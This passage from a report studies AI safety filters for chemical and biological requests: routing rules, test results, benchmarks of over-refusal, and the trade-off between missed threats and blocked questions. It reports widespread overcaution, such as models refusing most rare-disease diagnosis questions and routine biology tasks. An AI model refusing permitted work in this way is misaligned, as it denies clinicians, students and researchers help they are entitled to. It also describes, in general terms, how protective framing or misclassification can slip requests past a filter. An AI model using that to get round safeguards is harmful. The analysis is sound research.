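Its designers had evidence that models don't reliably make this connection themselves. They asked 22 models to identify 100 compounds taken from risk records and, in a separate conversation, to help make or obtain each one. Models gave substantive help 73% of the time when they had mentioned that a compound was regulated and 78% of the time when they hadn't, a difference that chance could explain.

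To assess the compound, the filter searches a registry of controlled substances and calculates four scores:

- how closely its structure resembles that of any compound already listed
- how close it is to a listed compound in nine properties, such as molecular weight
- how likely it is to act on any of 12 targets in the human body, such as opioid receptors, as predicted from its two-dimensional structure
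- the same prediction from its three-dimensional shape.

These scores have different scales, so the filter converts each one into a measure of how unusual it would be among ordinary compounds. If n ordinary compounds serve as the comparison and k of them score at least as high, the value is

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

If three of 399 ordinary compounds score at least as high, p is 4 ÷ 400, or 1%. The filter then adds the negative logarithms of the four values and flags the compound if the total exceeds a threshold. Several moderately unusual scores can therefore together produce a flag.

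A small language model classifies the action in each request as descriptive, protective, transformative (making or changing a compound) or acquisition. The last two are operational. This works only if the compound's name doesn't affect the label. In a test that inserted 104 compounds into 32 requests, the compound changed the label in 11.4% of cases for the original model, but in only 0.06% for a version trained on the task.

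### The routing rules

The filter classifies two versions of each request, one plain and one with an academic framing. It then goes through these rules in order and applies the first one that fits:

1. If an input is invalid or incomplete, or two labels tie exactly, the request goes to review.
2. If both versions are descriptive or protective, the request goes ahead, even if the compound is flagged.
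3. If at least one version is operational and the scores flag the compound, the filter intercepts the request.
4. If at least one version is operational and the registry lists the compound, the filter intercepts the request.
5. If nothing flags the compound but one version is operational and the other isn't, the request goes to review.
6. If both versions are operational and the evidence about the compound is incomplete, the request goes to review.
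7. If the evidence is complete and neither the scores nor the registry flag the compound, the request goes ahead.

Tools don't run for an intercepted request or for one under review. The difference is that a request under review still needs a decision.

Rule 2 allows the toothpaste question whatever the lists contain, but rule 4 would stop a request to make sodium fluoride if the registry listed the compound.

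Rule 4 is a database override with an extra condition, which can make a match much stronger evidence of a threat. In the earlier example, overriding on every match caught 1.5 more threats but added about 5,000 false positives, so only 0.03% of the extra labels were correct. Suppose that one in 50 of those harmless requests is operational, that all the missed threats are operational, and that the classifier identifies operational requests correctly. The override then catches the same 1.5 threats but adds only about 100 false positives, so about 1.5% of the extra labels are correct. That is enough to justify the override even if a missed threat is only 99 times as bad as a false positive.

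The weak point is rule 2. If the classifier wrongly labels an operational request as harmless, the evidence about the compound no longer matters. Checking two versions helps, because both must be labeled harmless, but the classifier may well make the same mistake on both.

### The joint test

The researchers tested the whole system on 492 compounds and 64 request templates, 16 for each kind of action. The US government had scheduled the 82 risk compounds after 2016. The other 410 were reference compounds from a large database of molecules with measured biological activity. The scores relied on models and thresholds frozen at 2016, while the registry dated from September 2026.

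| Requests | Number | Intercepted | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational, risk compounds | 2,624 | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Operational, reference compounds | 13,120 | 4.1% | 21.0% | 74.9% |
| Descriptive, all compounds | 7,872 | 0.6% | 2.8% | 96.6% |
| Protective, all compounds | 7,872 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The filter allowed 98.3% of descriptive and protective requests taken together.

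For operational requests, each risk compound had the same outcome with every template, so the 93.9% means 77 of 82 compounds. The 95% range for 82 compounds is about 87% to 97%. The registry alone flagged 25 compounds, the scores alone flagged 18, both flagged 34, and neither flagged 5.

The registry and the scores complement each other well. The registry missed 23 compounds and the scores missed 30. If those misses were independent, both would have missed about 8 of the same compounds, but they shared only 5. By contrast, the two detectors in SafeScientist mostly failed on the same tasks. However, an earlier list, from 2016, would have matched none of the 82 compounds, because the government hadn't scheduled them yet.

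The 5 unflagged compounds went to review because the evidence about them was incomplete. If the evidence had been complete and there was still no flag, rule 7 would have allowed the requests. The zero in the "allowed" column is therefore partly due to gaps in the records.

Those gaps also caused most of the delays for harmless chemistry. The filter stopped a quarter of operational requests about reference compounds, but it flagged only 17 of these compounds because of their scores. Another 86 went to review because someone needed to check their identity or source. An operator could remove most of these delays by improving the records, without changing the threshold.

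All 269 restricted descriptive requests came from two templates. One was a request to explain the fields in an approval form for obtaining a sample, which the filter stopped for 47% of the compounds. The other was a request to edit a factual summary. Both used operational vocabulary for clerical work, which the classifier sometimes misclassified as the operation itself.

The perfect result on protective requests is encouraging, but it comes from only 16 templates. If each template counts as one independent sample, as with BioFirewall's near-identical research plans, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongful restrictions is 17%.

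Real traffic would be harder for several reasons:

- The researchers had examined the wording of the templates during development, although none of the exact text was in the training data.
- The risk compounds came from records of known risks, so the test doesn't show how the filter handles hazards that nobody has recorded.
- The registry covers only part of US federal law.
- Medicines and psychoactive drugs make up 89% of the wider chemical collection, so the results are more informative about drug control than about chemical weapons.
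- The tools were simulated, with no laboratory equipment attached.

### The false-alarm budget and new compounds

The scores have a false-alarm limit of 5%, similar to the ceilings on false positives that Anthropic used for its classifiers. In a separate test of how well the scores keep up with new compounds, the researchers set the threshold so that at most 320 of 6,401 ordinary compounds would exceed it. The filter then flagged between 4.4% and 5.4% of 6,653 other ordinary compounds, depending on which year's records it used, so the limit held only approximately.

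One ordinary compound in 20 would be far too many to flag if every flag led to a block. The rate is more tolerable here because flags do not affect descriptive and protective requests. The one-in-20 budget counts compounds rather than requests, so it understates the effect of flagging a common chemical.

For this test, the researchers reviewed 132 occasions when the US government had scheduled a compound. They checked whether the filter could have flagged each compound using only earlier regulatory records. The design ruled out exact registry matches. In 25 of the 132 cases, there were too few earlier listings to calculate a score.

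Chemical properties and similarity to listed compounds together flagged 90 of the remaining 107 compounds, or 84%. They caught 57 of the 58 compounds whose core ring structure was already in the records, but only 33 of the 49 with a new core structure. Similarity therefore extends a list beyond its exact entries, but it becomes less reliable the more a compound differs from those regulators have already seen.

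Adding predictions of biological activity brought the number of compounds caught to 89 of 107, one fewer than before. These predictions should help with new structures, because they don't depend on resemblance to a listed compound. But the new scores also raise the totals of ordinary compounds, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 5%. A compound benefits only if the new scores raise its total by more than the threshold rises.

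The researchers also simulated an out-of-date list, using a preliminary and somewhat different set of compounds. When the records were four years old, detection of familiar structures fell from 88.9% to 82.2%, and detection of new ones fell from 42.5% to 37.5%. An operator who doesn't update the list will therefore miss more compounds of both kinds, even if the filter also uses similarity scores.

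### Training the distinction into a model

In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the difference between a hazardous molecule and a harmful request to a model that reads both text and molecular structures. During training, one small classifier learned to recognize hazardous molecules and another to recognize requests for practical procedures. The training data included harmful and legitimate requests involving 618 hazardous molecules, as well as ordinary chemistry tasks.

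The trained model refused 1% of legitimate requests about hazardous molecules, down from 2% with text alone and 5% when it also received the structure. But it also refused 15.6% and 10.7% of ordinary chemistry tasks, none of which the original model had refused. Applying the method to another model raised refusals of ordinary tasks from less than 1% to more than 35%.

Many ordinary chemistry tasks ask for a procedure, so the model may have become overly likely to flag procedures in general. It would then give too much weight to the requested action and too little to the substance, which is the opposite of the usual mistake. Explicit routing rules make this error easier to find because a reviewer can see whether the substance or the action caused the block.

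### When the protective purpose is a pretense

If a filter lets protective questions through, people with harmful plans have a reason to present their questions as protective. Anyone can claim to be a doctor or a safety officer, and a chatbot usually can't check the claim.

Users can lie, which is a good reason not to rely on what they say about themselves. Lies matter much less if the filter judges the content requested. Someone who lies to get advice on treating nerve agent exposure learns only first aid. If a user claims to run a poison clinic and asks how to make the poison, the request is operational, and the answer would be just as dangerous if the clinic were real.

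A government could call any stockpile peaceful, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the stated purpose. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, this requirement protects against abuse of the test of intent. A filter can likewise check whether the stated purpose calls for the requested content. A doctor treating a poisoning needs to know the symptoms and the antidote, but not how to produce the poison.

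*ChemGuard-MS* provides some evidence that this can work. It tested requests that combined several actions, at least one of them operational. The filter intercepted or held all 820 that involved risk compounds, so adding another action never got an operational request through. The filter also allowed all 984 requests that combined only descriptive and protective actions. These requests came from only 12 templates, and nobody adapted them to deceive the filter, so determined users could well get operational requests past it.

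A filter that reads the model's answer has the advantage of judging the content directly. Li and colleagues rate answers on whether someone could carry them out and on how much they add to what is publicly available. An answer can rate highly on the second measure even if every fact in it is public, because assembling scattered facts into a workable plan can be the difficult part. Experts agreed with each other much more when they scored these two qualities separately (0.81 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they gave one overall score for harm (0.57).

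Judging questions by their content will still block some honest people. The treaty allows limited production of even Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, so a laboratory that tests protective masks could have a lawful reason to make a small amount. If it asked how, it would get the same refusal as someone planning a poisoning. Few people are in that position, and they should have better sources than a chatbot.

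The problem is larger in biology, where protective work such as making a live vaccine often requires the same steps as an attack. The operator then can't decide whether to help based on the stated purpose and the requested content, and needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity and an institution that can confirm the project.

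## What over-blocking costs and how it is measured

A filter over-blocks when it produces many false positives. Several studies from 2026 measured how often AI models refuse harmless questions about biology and chemistry, but they provide much less information about how the refusals harmed the people who asked. The measured rates vary greatly between studies, partly because researchers disagree about which refusals are mistakes.

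### Who meets false positives

| Who asks | What researchers have measured | What people have only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Refusals of school and exam questions | Worse learning |
| Clinicians | Refusals of medical questions, and the resulting drop in test scores | Harm to patients |
| Laboratory safety staff and emergency planners | Refusals of protective questions | Slower or worse responses to accidents |
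| Biologists | Refusals of research tasks | Delayed or abandoned research, and a move to less guarded models |

When a filter wrongly blocks a student's question, the student usually loses a little time. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small undated test from seconds0.pages.dev, the questions that Fable 5's filter blocked included one about natural selection in giraffes, which any biology textbook covers.

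Safety staff and emergency planners may have less time to look elsewhere after a refusal. In SciHazard, the closest measurement for these groups, standard models refused between 7% and 75% of harmless questions about defense, detection and emergency response. The benchmark doesn't show whether a refusal has ever delayed the response to a real spill.

Biologists increasingly use AI agents that carry out a long series of steps. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal at any step can end the job. If each of 20 steps had a 5% chance of refusal, and the chances were independent, only 36% of jobs would finish. Refusals probably cluster in certain subjects, so some projects would hardly ever finish while others would rarely be refused.

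Most accounts of lost research are personal. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes safeguards hindering work meant to prevent disease. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, comes from a user who pays for the service personally because their university has no budget for it. The user says the biology policy is forcing them to switch to other AI services. Neither post shows how common such experiences are.

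A biologist blocked by one model can find a good answer from another, and may pay very little for it. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) compared models' answers to a question about clinical metagenomics, which identifies microbes in a patient's sample by sequencing the DNA in it. The question was about how a laboratory method removes human DNA from the sample. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 answered, and a molecular biologist gave it 75%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each got 85%, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The comparison used one question and one grader, who had also written the question, so it can't rank the models.

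Biologists who switch models because of refusals are likely to move to ones with weaker safeguards. In *BioTIER*, no open-weight model refused more than about 47% of the prompts that a public model should refuse, while the most guarded closed model refused 96%. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers have switched for this reason.

### Medical questions that Claude Fable 5 refused

The most detailed figures on medicine come from *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. The study is from July 2026, before Anthropic retuned the biology filter in August, so its figures apply to a filter meant to block almost all biology. The researchers gave Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 eight sets of questions, four of them with images, and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

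| Test | Content | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Findings of medical papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams | 400 | 8.0% |

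Fable 5 refused no questions on the other two sets, which were about radiology. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on MedQA, PubMedQA and the text version of MedXpertQA, and none on RareBench.

Refusals on the licensing exam questions were concentrated in Step 1, the first part of the exam, which covers basic science. The later parts are more clinical. Step 1 accounted for 92.3% of the refusals but 45.1% of the answered questions. Based on these shares, Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and about 3% of the others. A medical student in the early years would therefore have met refusals about ten times as often as one preparing for the clinical parts.

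On RareBench, each question lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 questions when the prompt described it as a decision support system for a specialist physician. When the researchers repeated those questions in neutral wording, it still refused 1,011 of them, so a doctor could not have avoided most of the refusals by asking more plainly.

Refusal rates varied with the source of the cases. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases from one collection, and the refused cases that the researchers reviewed from it were mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. It refused 48.8% from another, where the cases it answered were mainly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they match the 1,011 refusals in the neutral rerun.) The researchers tested several other explanations, including whether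 the symptoms implied an early death, but none explained the pattern. The source didn't fully explain it either, since Fable 5 answered two Marfan syndrome cases and refused a third, all from the same collection.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much worse a block is than a fallback. On the licensing exam, Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, but on only 79.7% of all questions if refusals count as wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, scored 95.0%. If Opus 4.8 had answered the refused questions with its usual accuracy, the combined score would have been about 96%. Blocking therefore lowers the score by about 17 percentage points, and falling back lowers it by less than one. On the specialist text questions, where Fable 5 had a much larger lead over Opus 4.8, blocking lowers the score by about 8 points and falling back by about 2. These estimates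 assume that the refused questions were about as hard as the rest.

The fallback did not happen in this test. The researchers connected to Fable 5 through the API, the interface for software developers, and all 1,945 refusals came back labelled as Fable 5's own, with no answer from another model. seconds0.pages.dev used Anthropic's coding tool and also got an error message instead of an answer. For people who reached the model in these ways, C_block was the loss of the whole answer, so the argument that false positives do little harm when there is a fallback did not apply.

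Anthropic expects users to see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology after the August retuning. If refusals on the licensing exam fell by the same 85% as biology-related fallbacks overall, the rate would drop from 17.4% to about 2.6%. But the 85% is an average across Anthropic's products, and the reduction could be much larger for some subjects than for others.

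### How an average hides the specialists

The biomedical study contrasts its results with Anthropic's report that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both findings can be right, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

In this example with made-up numbers, a chatbot receives a million harmless questions, and 2% of them are about biology or chemistry.

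| Subject | Harmless questions | False-positive rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 0.02% | 196 |
| All subjects | 1,000,000 | 0.42% | 4,196 |

The filter wrongly blocks about one harmless question in 240 overall, but one in five of those about biology or chemistry. These subjects account for 95% of all false positives. A biologist who asks ten such questions a day would have an 89% chance of at least one block per day, if the blocks were independent.

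In general, if a subject makes up a share s of harmless questions, and the average false-positive rate is c, the rate for that subject can be as high as

c / s

If a filter blocks an average of 0.5% of harmless questions, it could block a quarter of those on a subject that makes up 2% of the total. It could block every question on a subject that makes up less than 0.5%. A ceiling on the average therefore protects small fields least, as with the graduate-level chemistry questions that Constitutional Classifiers often blocked.

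seconds0.pages.dev shows the same contrast on a small scale. The test used 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU. Fable 5's filter blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. It blocked 32 of the 45 on high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, including all 15 on high-school biology. Claude Opus 4.8 answered everything. The author is pseudonymous and the samples are tiny, but 15 blocks out of 15 is hard to explain by chance unless the filter was blocking most questions of that kind. The test's headline rate of 36% means very little, because it depends on how many questions the author took from each subject.

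In a milder example from chemistry, *onepot-Bench 0* tested Fable 5 on 800 basic questions about molecules, such as their weight or how many rings they contain. The model refused between 4.8% and 9.4% of the questions, and it refused more often when the researchers allowed it more reasoning.

An operator can avoid the problem by reporting a separate rate for each field. This requires sorting harmless traffic by subject, which a classifier can do, and collecting enough questions in each field to measure a low rate.

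### Do refusals follow surface words?

Biologists often complain that filters react to alarming words and ignore what the user wants. Wintermute and colleagues built their benchmark to test this in AI agents. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, many of them full of words like "pathogen", and 46 fictional tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that lets a model open files and run tools) and ran each task three times.

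Depending on the combination, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model examined the task. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%.

Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because good filters set to different thresholds would also produce it.

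The stronger evidence is that nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. A filter that recognized the actual danger would do the opposite. LatchBio suggested a similar explanation for the mistakes of the six open classifiers it tested on some of the same tasks. However, the experts deliberately put alarming words in the routine tasks and kept obvious ones out of the hazardous tasks. The result shows that the filters rely heavily on such words when the wording misrepresents the danger, which probably happens much less often in ordinary traffic.

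More reasoning did not clearly solve the problem. In a second version of the test, the researchers asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of the routine tasks, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. GPT-5.5 and Grok recognized somewhat more hazards, but the filters had blocked so many tasks that few of the agents' own decisions were left to study.

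Weidener and colleagues asked models to help with protein design, and some of the prompts involved only ordinary human proteins. Anthropic's models refused 10% of these harmless prompts when the task was to predict a protein's structure, but 84% when it was to design an enzyme. The proteins were harmless in both cases, so the refusals seem to depend on the requested action as well as the protein. The filters may be reacting to words for the action, such as "design", but the researchers did not reword the prompts to test this.

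### Why the refusal rate misranks models

Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group ask for the same kind of work on three different targets:

- **Benign:** a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that needs a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens.
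- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from a select agent or an organism that needs the highest level of containment.

Researchers ran each prompt five times on 18 leading models and, for comparison, one older open model. Three other language models classified the responses. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

The study used Youden's J to measure how well a model distinguishes dual-use prompts from benign ones. J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign prompts. A model that refuses everything gets 0, as does one that refuses nothing. A perfect score is 1.

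| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most but hardly distinguished benign prompts from dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 had the best J, though it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6 but no more dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused them all. Its higher overall refusal rate could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

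*onepot-Bench 0* found the same problem in chemistry. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost every request to make a controlled substance, but it also refused about 95% of requests to make benign substances and scored only about 23 out of 100.

Youden's J is better than a refusal rate, but it also assumes a particular trade-off between errors, because it gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one point of false positives. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, this weighting is right only when a missed threat is about 100,000 times as bad as a false positive. At that base rate, Opus 4.6 would be a better choice than Grok 4.20, despite its lower J, if a missed threat were more than about 166,000 times as bad as a false positive.

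The ranking also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues wrote another 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse. When they used these in place of the dual-use prompts, the J of Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.13 to 0.92, making it one of the best models by this measure. It scored well because it refused clearly harmful requests and answered most of the others.

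Refusal rates also don't count partial answers. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave incomplete or heavily qualified answers to at least 10% of them. The study did not check whether these answers were harmless changes of subject or nearly complete procedures with a warning attached. Refusal rates can also understate over-blocking. Across all the models, about 20% of responses to benign prompts were refusals, and roughly another 18% were incomplete or evasive.

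The company behind the study has an interest in the result. Rogue Scholar's *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) notes that the company sells AI tools for biology, but considers the findings hard to dismiss because the study used matched prompts and a separate set of clearly harmful ones.

### Three risk sets and several policies

*BioTIER* makes the choice of policy explicit. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three sets:

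- **Catastrophe Avoidance**, 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics. The researchers recommend that models refuse these for nearly everyone.
- **Biomedical DURC**, 149 prompts on dual-use research of concern. Models should refuse these for the public but could answer them for verified scientists.
- **Related Biology**, 144 prompts that models should always answer. Many are harmless questions close to a dangerous subject.

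Operators can use the sets to test a filter against their own policies. Suppose a model refuses everything in the first two sets and answers everything in the third. It makes no errors as a public chatbot, but with the same behavior in a service for verified scientists, it wrongly refuses 149 of the 293 prompts it should answer, a false-positive rate of 51%.

The researchers ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. Most models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology prompts, so over-blocking was rare on this test. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most guarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Most of the prompts they refused were close to a dangerous subject.

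Stricter filtering of dangerous prompts did not always increase over-blocking. When the researchers retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of the prompts in the first two sets, up from 45.5% in May, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Two other models became less strict on the dangerous prompts over the same period, so a published rate can be out of date within weeks.

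These results are hard to reconcile with the ones on protein design. The table compares refusals of prompts that each study's researchers considered benign.

| Model | Benign protein-design prompts refused | Benign general biology prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | about 2–5% |

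Part of the gap must come from the prompts. The general biology prompts are shorter and more conceptual, while the protein-design prompts ask for a detailed method, which a filter is more likely to treat as operational. That difference alone doesn't seem enough to explain why Kimi K2.6 went from refusing almost everything to almost nothing. Differences in how the researchers accessed the model or counted empty responses could also have contributed. Until someone runs both sets of prompts in the same way, neither rate is a reliable estimate of how often a biologist would be refused.

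### Who decides that a refusal was wrong?

The benchmarks score refusals of some similar requests in opposite ways. One routine task in the benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom development, and a refusal counts as over-blocking. One of the dual-use prompts by Weidener and colleagues asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and a refusal raises the model's score. The second toxin is a select agent, but the requested work is much the same.

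Neither group is obviously wrong. A binder can neutralize a toxin, so the request has a clear protective use, but a developer may not want a public model to help with any laboratory work on select agents. Biologists who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much research they would give up for a small reduction in risk.

Wintermute and colleagues accept that a test of refusals has "no single correct answer". They took their routine tasks from published papers, so a filter that refuses one is stricter than the journal that published the work. This is a sensible but imperfect reference point, because a journal reviews a finished paper by named scientists, while a filter screens requests from strangers.

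*BioTIER* included a prompt only if the experts reached a consensus on it. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also leaves out some of the most contested questions, which would make filters look more accurate than they are on real dual-use requests. The researchers acknowledge that the experts' risk thresholds are partly subjective.

Weidener and colleagues used three language models to classify responses, and their agreement was high, averaging 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the classifiers judged only whether each response was a refusal, so their agreement doesn't show whether the tested model should have refused. The researchers write that independent experts would need to decide that for the borderline prompts.

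The people who build the tests may also have different priorities. Companies that make software for biologists built or helped build two of the benchmarks, and both found frequent over-blocking. *BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, found little. Three studies are too few to show that priorities shaped the results, but each group chose which prompts to call harmless.

The developer of a deployed filter decides which blocks count as errors, and users mostly see the outcome. After Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's classifier, it asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback and then retrained the classifier. A biologist might still count blocks in the safety margin as errors, as well as blocks on dual-use work such as virology, which Anthropic considers correct.

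These two kinds of over-blocking need different remedies. A better classifier can shrink the safety margin, because the company would rather allow the harmless requests caught in it if it could reliably tell them from harmful ones. It can't resolve the dispute over virology, and might make it worse by blocking virologists more consistently. Virologists would need a different policy, such as access for verified researchers. If a developer published one false-positive rate for clearly harmless questions and a separate refusal rate for dual-use ones, readers could see how much of the over-blocking is error and how much is policy.

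## Weighing missed threats against blocked questions

A developer that blocks virology questions has judged that stopping threats justifies holding up research. The cost formula can turn that judgment into a threshold only if the developer has a value for C_miss, the cost of a missed threat. Estimates of C_miss can easily differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### The parts of the cost

A request can be dangerous and still lead to no harm, because many people who ask for something dangerous will never use it. The expected cost of missing one such request is the product of three quantities:

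C_miss = a × u × H

- a is the chance that the person means harm and is able to act on the answer
- u is how much the answer raises their chance of success, compared with what they could find elsewhere
- H is the harm that a successful attack would do.

The table gives each quantity a made-up low, middle and high value. As before, the unit of harm is one false positive, which wastes five minutes, and each victim of an attack loses 40 years of life.

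| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person means harm and can act (a) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Increase in the chance of success (u) | 0.01 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Deaths in a successful attack (H) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| C_miss, in false positives | about 4 | about 4,200 | about 4.2 million |
| Best threshold | 19% | 0.024% | 0.000024% |

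Each estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and together these uncertainties make the best threshold vary by a factor of about 800,000. Even one wrong estimate can change the decision. If a is 1 in 10,000 and the other two quantities keep their middle values, C_miss falls to about 420, which makes the high threshold better than the low one in the earlier example of a million requests.

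Intent and ability are hard to estimate because they don't vary independently. A state weapons program has laboratories and trained staff, but few such programs exist. People who want to poison someone are more common, but most lack the skill to make anything exotic. The model can also change who is able to act. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's risk categories, describes the first category as models that could significantly help people with only a basic technical background. According to the same summary, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as "very low but not negligible". That description could fit a chance of one in a thousand or one in ten million.

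Researchers have better evidence on what a model adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an Anthropic exercise in which teams worked on research scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's strongest model with fewer safeguards. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days in an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5, a weaker model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without Mythos 5.2 they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders found frequent errors of judgment. The model clearly saves time, but it is less clear how much it raises the chance of success, because writing an unworkable plan faster doesn't make it more dangerous.

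Any estimate of u also goes out of date. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that scores on tasks relevant to biological risk have risen over successive generations of models, even when refusals count against them.

The harm varies most of all, and an attack with a contagious pathogen could kill far more than the 10,000 people in the table.

### Expected cost and precaution

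An operator who wants to minimize expected cost must average over these possibilities. Suppose the three values in each row are equally likely and the rows are independent. The average C_miss over the 27 combinations is then about 213,000, roughly 50 times the middle estimate, because the high values raise the average much more than the low values reduce it. The best threshold drops to about 0.0005%. In the earlier example, 10 requests in a million, or 0.001%, were dangerous, so an average request is above this threshold before the classifier scores it. The filter should therefore block every request unless the classifier puts its probability of being dangerous below the threshold, which is about half the average.

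The case where all three quantities are high accounts for 73% of that average, so the answer depends mostly on the case for which the operator has the least evidence.

The best argument for the expected-cost approach is that it counts losses on both sides. Blocking a question usually wastes a few minutes, but it could occasionally delay a medical treatment. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins for 12 targets and that nearly 50% of them bound, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Binding a target is the first step in developing many drugs. If one false positive in a million led to the loss of as many years of life as an attack that kills 1,000 people, the average false positive would be about 4,200 times as bad as one that only wastes five minutes. With the middle estimate of C_miss, the best threshold would then rise from 0.024% to about 50%. One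 in a million may be much too high, since a blocked researcher can often get help elsewhere. But an operator who considers rare disasters only when counting missed threats will set the threshold too low.

The precautionary approach is based on how bad the worst outcome could be and on the lack of reliable probabilities. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a form of the precautionary principle under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A risk filter that follows this principle blocks doubtful content until there is good evidence that answering it is safe.

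The strongest reason to accept some wrongly blocked questions is that a missed threat can do irreversible harm. An operator can loosen an overly strict filter next month, and most users will have lost little. But the operator can't take back an answer that should have been blocked, and nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. The victims of an attack also never agreed to the risk, whereas users at least get something from the model in return for the inconvenience.

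The precautionary approach sets no limit on how strict a filter should be. Followed strictly, it would rule out releasing the model at all. The death of a patient waiting for a treatment is also irreversible. Irreversibility mainly justifies being strict while the operator is still learning about the risk, so it is a good reason for a strict filter at launch but a weaker one for keeping the filter equally strict after a year of testing and use.

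### Who complains

Operators usually hear far more about false positives than about missed threats. A user whose harmless question is blocked sees a notice and may be annoyed enough to report it, while someone who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to complain. If an attack follows, it may come months later, and investigators may never connect it to a chatbot.

In the earlier example, the low threshold wrongly blocks about 4,000 harmless requests in a million, and the high threshold blocks about 100. If one in 50 affected users complains, raising the threshold cuts complaints from 80 to 2. It also increases missed threats from 0.5 to 3, but nobody reports those. An operator who looks only at complaints will think the change was a success and may raise the threshold again.

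A long period without an attack wouldn't show that the higher threshold was safe. If one missed threat in a million leads to an attack, the extra 2.5 misses per million requests will cause one more attack per 400 billion requests, on average. Over those 400 billion requests, the operator would avoid about 31 million complaints.

Operators can correct for this by running the same set of dangerous test requests before and after every change to the filter. They can also look for missed threats in past conversations. For Fable 5 and models of similar capability, Anthropic introduced a rule at launch to keep business customers' data for 30 days. The company uses the data to detect attacks that extend over many requests and to find false positives. This reduces privacy for everyone whose conversations it keeps.

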